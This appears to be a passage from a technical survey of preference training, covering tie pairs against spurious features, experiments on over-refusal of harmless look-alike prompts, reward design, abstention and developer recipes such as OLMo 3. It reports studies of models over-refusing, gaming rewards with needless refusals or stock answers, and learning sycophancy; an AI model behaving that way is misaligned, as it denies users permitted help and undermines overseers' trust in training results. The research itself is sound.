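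The theorem holds "generically", which allows for an important exception. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and their scores are a weighted sum of the causal features, an exact fit to unlimited data gives the spurious features no weight. This is why Zhu and colleagues could prove that a reward model converges to the true weights. Spurious features gain weight when adding them predicts the label better than a weighted sum of the causal features alone. That seems likely in practice, because a network can measure length far more easily than it can judge quality.

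The approximation also assumes small margins, but those in the example average about 1.6, which is too large for it to be accurate. With the exact loss, very long training would make the length weight negligible next to the quality weight, because quality alone explains every label. Real training stops much earlier, and its first step raises the length weight by 0.3 for every 1 it adds to the quality weight.

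Moya and colleagues therefore also tested a small neural network that received causal and spurious features scrambled together. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time. The rate stayed about the same as they increased the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

A shortcut causes errors only if the correlation it relies on changes after training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varied the degree of spurious correlation between 10% and 90% in mathematics, instruction-following and document-based questions. More spurious correlation often, but not always, made the trained models worse.

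### How a tie removes a preference

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. The builder either labels each tie at random or includes it twice, once with each answer as the chosen one. If m is the margin of one answer over the other, the two copies have a combined DPO loss of

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})$$

The combined loss on the two copies is 1.39 when the margin m is 0, 1.63 when m is 1 or −1, and 2.25 when m is 2 or −2. Its slope is σ(m) − σ(−m), which is zero only when m is 0. At a margin of 2, the copy that agrees with the policy pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12, while the copy that disagrees pushes it down with 0.88. The margin shrinks until the two pushes balance at zero. Random labels have the same effect on average.

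The two answers in a tie have the same causal features, so in the weighted-sum model only the spurious weights can produce a margin between them, and only those weights shrink. In the earlier example, suppose ties make up 30% of the data and the tied answers differ in length by one unit. The weight on length then falls from 0.34 to 0.21, or to 0.10 if they differ by two units. The weight on quality rises slightly in both cases.

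By contrast, a preference graph such as GraphDPO leaves equal answers unordered, so it does not directly counteract a preference the policy has already learned from other pairs.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with 1 billion parameters. They gave it descriptions of two invented hotels and had it choose the better one for a user. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, did not affect quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in the training data.

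The researchers trained one model on 5,000 ordinary pairs and others on the same pairs plus ties, which made up 30% of the enlarged dataset. In the *informative* ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best values for all seven irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In the *uninformative* ties, these details followed the hotels' nearly equal quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 2,000 test pairs of each kind.

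| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points under the reversed correlation without lowering it on the original kind of data. However, uninformative ties, the control, achieved more than half of that gain, and nearly all of the gain when the correlation was removed. Moya and colleagues think that random labels on nearly equal hotels act as a weak form of regularization. The models with ties also trained on about 2,100 more pairs, and the experiment had no model with that many extra ordinary pairs. The comparison between informative and uninformative ties is cleaner because both models trained on the same amount of data. The model with informative ties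 was more accurate by 10 points under the reversed correlation and by 1 point when the correlation was removed.

A further test varied the share of ties and repeated each run five times. Accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%, so about half of the gain came with the first 10%.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie whose margin is already zero has no effect on training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Selective Tie Learning*. They train a model on ordinary pairs, then measure its margin on each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), which grows with the size of the margin. Another version, which needs more computation, also estimates whether each tie would move the weights in a useful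 direction.

They tested the method on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. Each pair in the emoji task had a safe and an unsafe answer. In most training pairs, they added more emojis to the safe answer than to the unsafe one, and in the test pairs they reversed this pattern. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without emojis.

| 500 ties added, correlation reversed | Hotels | Emojis |
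|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.6 | 59.3 |
| Largest margins | 92.1 | 68.4 |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Selecting ties reduces the total work less than it seems to, because the researchers had to train one model to score the ties and then another from scratch. The version that required more computation did about as well as the simple one on hotels and worse on emojis.

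Selecting by margin carries a risk in natural data that these tests avoid. If a judge wrongly declares two answers equal, a good model should still have a large margin between them. The method would then tend to select these mislabelled pairs and train the model to ignore a real difference in quality. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties.

### Ties as a third outcome

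Developers have often discarded ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes the Llama 3 developers saying they discarded pairs of similar responses. In its experiments on translation and summarization, adding ties to ordinary DPO made the models worse at the task, while loss functions designed for ties avoided this decline and kept the policy closer to the reference model. These results are consistent with the hotel results, in which the largest gains came from tests where the correlation had changed.

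Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed one such loss in *TODO*. In an example they give from UltraFeedback, two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois both score 8.5 and differ mainly in order and format, yet a widely used version of the dataset marks one as chosen. Their method allows either answer to win or the two to tie. The first answer wins with probability σ(m − α), where α is a positive constant that they set to 0.5. The probability of a tie is 1 minus both answers' chances of winning. With equal scores, each answer wins 38% of the time and the two tie 24% of the time.

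The loss for a recorded tie is, apart from a constant,

$$\log(1+e^{\alpha-m}) + \log(1+e^{\alpha+m})$$

With α at 0, this is the loss for a tie labelled both ways. At a margin of 2, setting α to 0.5 changes the slope only from 0.76 to 0.74, so the two methods treat ties almost identically. They differ more on ordinary pairs, where TODO's loss has a steeper slope because the chosen answer's margin has to exceed α.

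Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs, varying the share of ties. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the model's answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 1 to 10.

| Share of ties | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO did better than DPO at every share of ties, but its best score came from data without ties. Its advantage on this model must therefore come from how it treats ordinary pairs. The ties replaced ordinary pairs instead of adding to them, which may explain why both columns fall. Llama 3-8B had its best TODO score with 20% ties. None of these tests changed a spurious correlation between training and testing, so they don't show whether TODO reduces reliance on shortcuts.

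### Who decides that two answers are equal

In the hotel experiment, a formula determined quality, so the researchers knew which hotels were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues relied on GPT-4's scores instead. A judge biased toward long answers will rate a long, slightly worse answer equal to a short, better one. Training on that tie teaches the model that extra length makes up for slightly lower quality.

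Readers raised this problem in the comments on a blog post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. One commenter described a builder who can't observe true quality but has two judgements of it, one careful and one quick, with strongly correlated errors. One of the researchers agreed that training on ties can't make a model more accurate than the careful judgement. Ties can still reduce the model's reliance on features that look good only on a quick judgement.

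Disagreement among raters can also look like a tie. If half the raters want a full answer to a borderline question and half want a refusal, the pooled labels split evenly, as they would if every rater found the two responses equally good. Training on such a pair makes the model indifferent between answering and refusing, which may not be what either group wants.

The hotel data are also unusually simple. The model only has to pick one of two options, and the researchers can change the irrelevant details without affecting quality. In ordinary chat data, a longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, so shortening it also changes the quality. Blank and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters pick up unintended differences from real preference data. No comparable experiment shows that adding ties removes this effect, and Moya and colleagues call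 tests on natural data an important next step.

### What ties could do about over-refusal

None of these studies measured how often a model trained with ties refuses harmless requests. The emoji task used safety data, but it tested only whether the model preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one.

The closest evidence on adding ties comes from Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. When both answers in a pair were refusals, choosing the winner at random amounted to adding a randomly labelled tie. Refusal rates still fell sharply on harmful prompts. The effects of random labels cancel only on average, and each update can still lower the probability of what the two refusals share. Putting both copies of a tie, one with each answer as the winner, into the same training step might be safer. Their effects would cancel completely when the margin is zero, as it is for every pair at the start of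 training. Nobody has tested whether this would have prevented the fall in refusals.

Ties are also poorly suited to correcting over-refusal triggered by a word in the prompt, such as "kill", because both answers in a tie respond to the same prompt. A tie between two equally good answers, one with a warning and one without, could reduce a model's preference for unnecessary warnings. But a refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless question are not equally good, so labelling them as a tie would be a mistake. To teach the model to answer such questions, the builder needs ordinary pairs in which the helpful answer is preferred to the refusal.

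## Experiments on refusals that spread to harmless requests

The simplest safety dataset contains only harmful prompts and marks a refusal as the right answer to each. It has no *look-alikes*, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (such as the question about killing a Python process). How far refusal spreads therefore depends on which other prompts the network already represents similarly to the harmful ones.

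Most experiments on this problem use supervised fine-tuning, some use reinforcement learning, and few use preference pairs. The mechanism should be much the same with pairs, because DPO also makes refusals more likely by changing weights that all prompts share. The size of the effect may differ, though, since in Blank and colleagues' study DPO spread sycophancy more strongly than supervised fine-tuning did.

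### From a harmful prompt to a harmless one

Suppose a network scores refusing relative to helping by adding up one weight for each feature of the prompt. "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" has three features: the phrase "how do I", the word "kill" and a harmful intent. "How do I kill a Python process?" has only the first two.

1. A record that prefers refusal on the question about the dog raises all three weights, say by 1 each.
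2. The score for refusing rises by 3 on that question. It also rises by 2 on the Python question, which is not in the data.
3. More records about harmful prompts repeat the effect, and no record reverses it.

Adding a pair that prefers help on the Python question lowers the weights of "how do I" and "kill" by 1 each, so only the weight on harmful intent grows. The score for refusing rises by 1 on the question about the dog and stays the same on the Python question. The model learns the right distinction, but it learns to refuse the harmful prompt only a third as fast. This may be one reason adding look-alikes often makes a model slightly less safe.

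### Learned similarity between prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this spread in supervised fine-tuning. They describe it with an approximate rule:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here x is a harmful training prompt, x′ is any other prompt, and K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to changes in its weights. In the example above, K is the number of shared features.

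The Huawei researchers trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of toxic test prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of look-alikes. The smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. K between toxic prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed fairly constant, so refusal training did not teach the model to separate them.

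Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before refusal training, using 500 toxic prompts and 250 look-alikes from XSTest, a hand-written benchmark. A *contrastive loss* made a middle layer's representations more similar for prompts of the same kind and less similar for prompts of different kinds. For comparison, they added the same 250 look-alikes to refusal training as ordinary examples with helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of look-alikes from two other benchmarks that each model answered, and the percentage of its answers to toxic prompts that were safe.

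| Model and training | OR-Bench, hard subset | OKTest | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training only | 34 | 87 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, look-alikes as examples | 53 | 85 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage first | 71 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training only | 59 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, look-alikes as examples | 59 | 87 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive stage first | 85 | 92 | 91 |

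The contrastive stage did better than the added examples, but the look-alikes made up a third of its prompts and only about 1% of the examples in ordinary training. A fairer comparison would add many more answered look-alikes to ordinary training. On Llama-3-8B, the contrastive stage also lowered accuracy on the OpenBookQA science questions from 45% to 39%, and an AI judge preferred the new model's general answers to those of the refusal-only model in only 46% of comparisons.

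### Harmless cues that trigger refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues ask which parts of a harmful prompt a model learns to associate with refusing. One training prompt is a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but training links them to refusal along with the deception. The researchers call such cues *refusal triggers*.

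They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt as a harmless one that kept these cues. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less similar to the original. The table gives the percentage of these harmless prompts that an "uncensored" Llama 3 model refused. This model rarely refused anything before the supervised training.

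| Harmless prompt | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rewrite | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Loosely related | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

When trained on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything in this test. In the last column, harmless examples with helpful answers had 80% of the weight in the loss. They reduced refusals most on the prompts least like the harmful ones.

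Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 of the closest rewrites, paired with helpful answers. Refusals on the hard subset of OR-Bench fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. The success rate of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 0% to 2.1%. Similarity to the harmful prompts was again important, as refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21% to 60% when the researchers used the loosely related rewrites instead of the closest ones.

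The improvement over Alpaca is probably exaggerated, because a model that refuses 96% of mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions is an unusually poor baseline. Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture, and their models still answered most look-alikes on nearly every benchmark. In the paper's supervised experiments, refusals on every benchmark were at or above the level before training, although the text describes them as falling below it. On OR-Bench, the original model refused only 16.8% of the prompts.

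The same replacement helped in reinforcement learning, where a rule-based reward checked whether each response was harmful. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 98.5% to 57.1%. The loss of safety was larger, as the HEx-PHI success rate rose from 0.3% to 9.7%.

### When the data already include look-alikes

Over-refusal can persist even when the training data include look-alikes with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights. They also used supervised examples. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus the log-probability of answering it helpfully. One training step on harmful prompts changes m by approximately

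$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}} \cdot \bar g - g_{\text{help}} \cdot \bar g\big)$$

The step size is η, and ḡ is the combined gradient of the harmful prompts. Of the other two gradients, one would teach the model to refuse the look-alike and the other would teach it to help. If ḡ is more similar to the refusal gradient than to the helping gradient, the step makes refusing the look-alike more likely relative to helping.

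In Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals spread to harmless requests. Refusals repeat the same phrases, so gradients from different harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers differ from prompt to prompt, so their gradients are more scattered. The refusals may therefore outweigh a few helpful examples even when every label is correct.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's representations of prompts in two dimensions. Look-alikes and harmful prompts were separate at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. So the model may detect the difference and then lose it before writing an answer, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions.

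The training set had 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts, and 100 look-alikes (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) with helpful answers. The method, GOAL, adds a contrastive loss to ordinary fine-tuning. It also finds the ten dominant directions in the harmful prompts' gradients and removes them from the look-alikes' gradients. The table gives the percentage of hard OR-Bench look-alikes that each model answered.

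| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 |

For both Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples. On Gemma, the same examples slightly lowered compliance on this benchmark but raised it from 70% to 81% on XSTest. GOAL gave the highest figure for all three models, and its safety scores were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning or slightly higher. It is less clear why GOAL works, because the pull in the formula comes from the harmful prompts' gradients, which GOAL leaves unchanged.

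### Refusal statements and reasons

A refusal usually has two parts, a statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated them in a supervised experiment. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, and changed only the form of the answers to the harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. MaliciousInstruct is a benchmark of harmful prompts.

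| Answers to harmful training prompts | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 2 |
| Reason, then statement | 60 | 54 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80 | 72 | 5 |

Removing the statement raised compliance with XSTest's look-alikes from 39% to 71%. Reasons that named the requested action, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", raised compliance more than reasons about "this kind of behavior", which gave 66%. Compliance also rose in Mistral-7B, from 49% to 75% without the statement and to 83% with reasons that named the requested action.

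Safety declined only slightly. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose by four points on Llama and six on Mistral, and the models with and without the statement were about equally safe on four tests with jailbreak-style prompts.

Kim and Kim attribute the false refusals to the refusal statement, but one of their tests suggests that its wording is only part of the cause. When they put the friendly phrase "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, compliance with XSTest's look-alikes was 44%, almost as low as with a refusal statement. When they replaced the single refusal statement with 15 different ones, compliance was 55%, about halfway between the results for the fixed statement and no statement. Much of the drop in compliance therefore comes from using a fixed opening, whatever it says.

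A likely reason is that a fixed opening is very easy to learn. The model can learn to produce the same few words whenever a prompt contains something like "kill" or "steal", and the rest of the answer follows from those words. To give a reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to use more of the prompt. Consistent with this, the model trained with statements was more certain of its first word on harmful prompts and look-alikes. The researchers also checked which words in XSTest's look-alikes most influenced the output. When the training data included statements, the most influential words were risky ones in 61% of cases and words with little meaning in another 30%. When it included only reasons, they were meaningful parts of the request in 99% of cases.

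In another test, the researchers added the refusal statement only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. They did this separately for five words and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 88% to 72%, while models trained with statements on the other words stayed between 88% and 90%. The effect was less specific for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but also fell to 42% when the statement accompanied any of the other four words.

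The difference between reasons and statements also appeared without training. When the researchers put two example answers to harmful prompts in Llama's instructions, Llama complied with 52% of XSTest's look-alikes if the examples had a statement and a reason, and 81% if they had only a reason.

None of these tests used preference pairs, where a fixed opening could be an even stronger shortcut because it would distinguish nearly every chosen answer to a harmful prompt from the rejected one. Developers could reduce this risk by varying how the chosen refusals begin, or by choosing answers that begin with the reason for refusing.

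### Pairs that reject the refusal

In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) used DPO on pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal. They started from Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, which they had fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 20,000 toxic ones with safe answers.

The researchers gave this model harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful and kept the 2,013 that it refused. For each prompt, the model's refusal became the rejected response. GPT-4o wrote eight alternatives, GPT-4 Turbo filtered out any refusals, and the remaining response that a reward model scored as most helpful became the chosen response. They also added 166 toxic prompts, each with two answers written by GPT-4o, a very safe one as the chosen response and a very unsafe one as the rejected response.

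Over-refusal fell from 45.2% to 15.0%, and the researchers report comparable safety. One of their two over-refusal tests came from the same collection as the training prompts, with overlapping prompts removed, so it does not measure how well the improvement extends to other kinds of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Training on this mixture could make the model refuse less often in general, even when a request is harmful. A refusal is the rejected response in at least 92% of the pairs, so refusing less would lower the loss on most of them, and only the 166 toxic pairs discourage it. Razin and colleagues used different pairs, but their experiment showed that refusals of harmful prompts can fall sharply. Karaman and colleagues controlled the number of toxic pairs by tuning a threshold on the safety scores.

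The earlier supervised stage had an even larger effect on over-refusal. Over-refusal was 94.4% after training on GPT-3.5's safe answers to 2,000 toxic prompts, and 45.2% after training on GPT-4o's answers to 20,000. Both the model that wrote the answers and the number of prompts changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training on ordinary instructions can be enough to make a model more cautious. When the training data contained no toxic prompts, replacing GPT-3's answers with GPT-4o's raised refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts, which look toxic but are harmless, from 2% to between 14% and 20%, depending on how the researchers selected the answers. The share of safe responses to toxic prompts rose from 55% to over 90%. As with sycophancy, the model seems to have learned caution from answers that do not show it directly.

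### Rewarding help on harmless prompts

In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the chosen and rejected labels. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model that reasons before it answers, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench. On harmless prompts, the reward was the average of a general reward model's score and a GPT-5-mini rating that penalised refusals.

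On harmful prompts, the final answer earned a reward for being safe, while the reasoning before it earned a separate, capped reward for exploring harmful ideas. Kim and Kumar argue that working through the harmful reading of a prompt can help a model judge whether the prompt really is harmful.

They combined safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts that look harmful into a score from 0 to 1. Their model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930. A version without the reward for harmful reasoning scored 0.892, and one that applied the sum of both rewards to the whole response scored 0.910. All three versions had the reward for helping on harmless prompts, so the experiment does not measure how much that reward reduced over-refusal. The researchers included the harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing everything.

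In their early runs, behaviour also spread from harmful to harmless prompts in other ways. When they applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning on harmful prompts became more and more harmful. Reasoning on harmless prompts then became more harmful too, and the answers became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards prevented this.

### Rewards on ambiguous prompts

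A reward can also teach a model to over-refuse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, some of them risky and some ambiguous. The first reward deliberately favoured refusing ambiguous prompts, and the second reversed that preference.

| Prompt | First reward: refuse | First reward: answer | Second reward: refuse | Second reward: answer |
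|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Under the first reward, refusing an ambiguous prompt earns 1.5 points more than answering it, whatever the image shows. When the model can't tell whether a prompt is risky or harmless, refusing also has the higher expected reward if the chance that the prompt is risky exceeds one third, because answering a risky prompt earns 6 points less than refusing it, while refusing a harmless one earns 3 points less than answering it.

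The training data were just over that threshold. Without ambiguous prompts, they contained 234 risky prompts and 415 harmless ones, so 36% were risky. A model that refused everything would have earned 0.24 points more per prompt than one that answered everything. With ambiguous prompts included, it would have earned 0.73 points more. Under the second reward's scores, refusing everything would earn 0.02 points more per prompt on the data without ambiguous prompts and 0.09 points less on the data with them.

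Yao and colleagues used a larger model to judge how often the trained models exploited the reward, for example by refusing needlessly or giving a stock answer. With ambiguous prompts in the data, the rate for the smallest model was 48.1% under the first reward and 30.6% under the second. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 39.3% and 19.9%.

Most of this improvement probably did not come from reversing the order on ambiguous prompts. The second reward also gives credit for using words from a reference answer, and it halves the weight of the scores in the table. In the data without ambiguous prompts, where the reversal can have no effect, the smallest model's rate still fell by 17.1 points, from 42.6% to 25.5%. It fell by 17.5 points when the data included ambiguous prompts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the drops were 16.6 points without ambiguous prompts and 19.4 points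 with them.

The rewards also do little to encourage partial help, because they count any response that contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to" as a refusal. A response that declines one part of a harmless request and helps with the rest therefore gets the same behaviour score as a flat refusal.

### "I don't know" as a parallel case

A model that says "I don't know" too often has a similar problem. Builders usually want a correct answer to rank first, an abstention second and a wrong answer last. If abstaining is the preferred response in every training pair, the data contain no examples of a correct answer ranked above an abstention. Similarly, safety data without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones contain no examples of helping ranked above refusing.

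Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, included both comparisons. They asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, each question ten times. If at least seven answers were correct, they counted the question as known and built a pair in which the correct answer was preferred to "I don't know". Otherwise, they preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer the model had given with high confidence. Their dataset had 20,000 training questions, about 60% of them known.

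The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then trained on the pairs with methods including DPO and ORPO. ORPO combines a comparison of the two responses with further imitation of the chosen one. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of all test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
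| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the highest total, but the model lost a quarter of its correct answers. Its training included correct answers to the known questions but did not specifically penalise abstaining on them. DPO added that penalty and restored the correct answers, but it also removed most of the abstentions. ORPO's results fell between the two. Because the total counts an abstention as equal to a correct answer, it does not show how much useful knowledge the supervised model failed to provide.

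The mix of pairs may explain why DPO reduced abstention so much. "I don't know" is the rejected response in about 60% of the pairs and the chosen one in about 40%. To the extent that the model can't tell known questions from unknown ones, the pairs push it to abstain less. A larger share of unknown questions should push it to abstain more. The ranking of the methods also depended on the test. When the prompt included a few worked examples, a related pairwise method called CPO did best, with a total of 67.3%, compared with 66.5% for ORPO and 64.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

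Song and colleagues split the three-way order across different questions. A ranked list could instead put all three responses under each question, so that "I don't know" would rank in the middle regardless of the share of known questions. Its score would stay at 0, as partial help's did in the earlier ranking. With the same preference rate of 80% and β of 1, a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time, wrongly 10% and abstains 10% would see its abstentions fall to 4%. If it were wrong 80% of the time and correct 10%, its abstentions would rise from 10% to 15%. This assumes that training can make the correct answer more likely on a question the model usually gets wrong. If the model cannot recognise that answer, training it to prefer the answer to "I don't know" may encourage guessing.

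## What developers report and what audits of released models find

Developers of released models make many training choices at once and seldom test each one separately. Their reports still show how they build preference data, and a few describe failures that the developers traced to that data.

### Recipes before 2025

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on all the pairs from each ranking together, because the model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass over shuffled pairs trains on it eight times. Keeping the ranking's 36 pairs together produces one update, and the model processes each answer only once.

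*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's six-round procedure. Annotators compared answers from two different models and marked the one they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Some records also have an edited answer that ranks above the other two, which makes a ranked list of three. The developers trained only on pairs in the two strongest categories. In each round, they used all the available data for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO. The answers in those batches probably came from models closest to the one in training.

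### OLMo 3 and deliberately weak answers

Zephyr's developers picked the rejected answer at random from all but the best, whereas the Allen Institute for AI made its rejected answers as bad as it could. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute's developers first tried to update an older recipe in which several models answer each prompt and a GPT model judges the answers. Switching to newer answering models and to GPT-4.1 as the judge did not improve the average score. The developers suspect that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They then made sure that every set of answers included some from weak models and marked the lowest-scoring answer as rejected.

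They also built pairs without a judge, using the delta learning recipe of Geng and colleagues. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The table compares the recipes on a 7-billion-parameter development model. The average covers nine benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | BIG-Bench Hard |
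|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 |
| The previous OLMo model's data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs combined | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 |

Rejecting the worst answer raised the average score by only 1.1 points, but scores improved on all nine benchmarks. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results for sets of five answers.

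Combining the two kinds of pairs raises the average score by 2.8 points over the Qwen pairs alone, but about 70% of that gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard. The average on the other eight benchmarks rises by one point.

For the version of OLMo 3 that reasons before it answers, the developers found that more supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse. The model improved when they trained it with DPO, using the same kind of reasoning as the preferred response and reasoning from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. In tests with such pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving between 75,000 and 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition kept rising. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset, as they did the learning rate.

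Blank and colleagues later found that the pairs written by the two Qwen models spread sycophancy. None of the nine benchmarks tests for sycophancy, so a developer who chose a recipe by its average score would not have noticed it. The recipe also does not select for or against refusals. About a tenth of the prompts in the full preference dataset come from safety collections, and in the pairs made without a judge, the large model's answer is always chosen, whether or not it is a refusal.

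### LLM-jp-4 and limits on length

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), the report on a family of open Japanese models, describes a more recent recipe. Each model wrote four answers to every prompt, so all the pairs were on-policy at the start of training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, or for safety from 1 to 5 if the prompt came from a safety collection. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

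LLM-jp-4's developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. For safety pairs, they required a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 point. A one-point gap can separate two refusals that differ only in quality, the kind of pair that lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model trained on 154,561 pairs, of which 1,193 (0.8%) came from the safety collection. The evaluation compares the finished models with other models, so it doesn't show what the pairs contributed.

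Both teams limited the difference in length between the two answers. Before filtering, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of OLMo 3's pairs. Its developers capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat prompts and multi-turn conversations. This lowered scores on mathematics tests at first, but the model did better after the reinforcement learning that followed. They think shorter answers made better use of the limited space for each response in that stage. The LLM-jp-4 developers dropped every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

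These filters can remove comparisons between refusing and helping. A refusal of 30 tokens can stay in a pair with an answer of up to 130 tokens under the OLMo 3 limit, or up to 45 under the LLM-jp-4 limit. In the example about the Python process, the refusal D is one sentence and the full answer A covers three operating systems, so the pair that prefers A to D would probably fail both limits. The filters also remove pairs in which a short refusal is preferred to a long harmful answer. Whether they increase or reduce over-refusal depends on which of these two kinds of pair they remove more of.

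### Rule-based rewards

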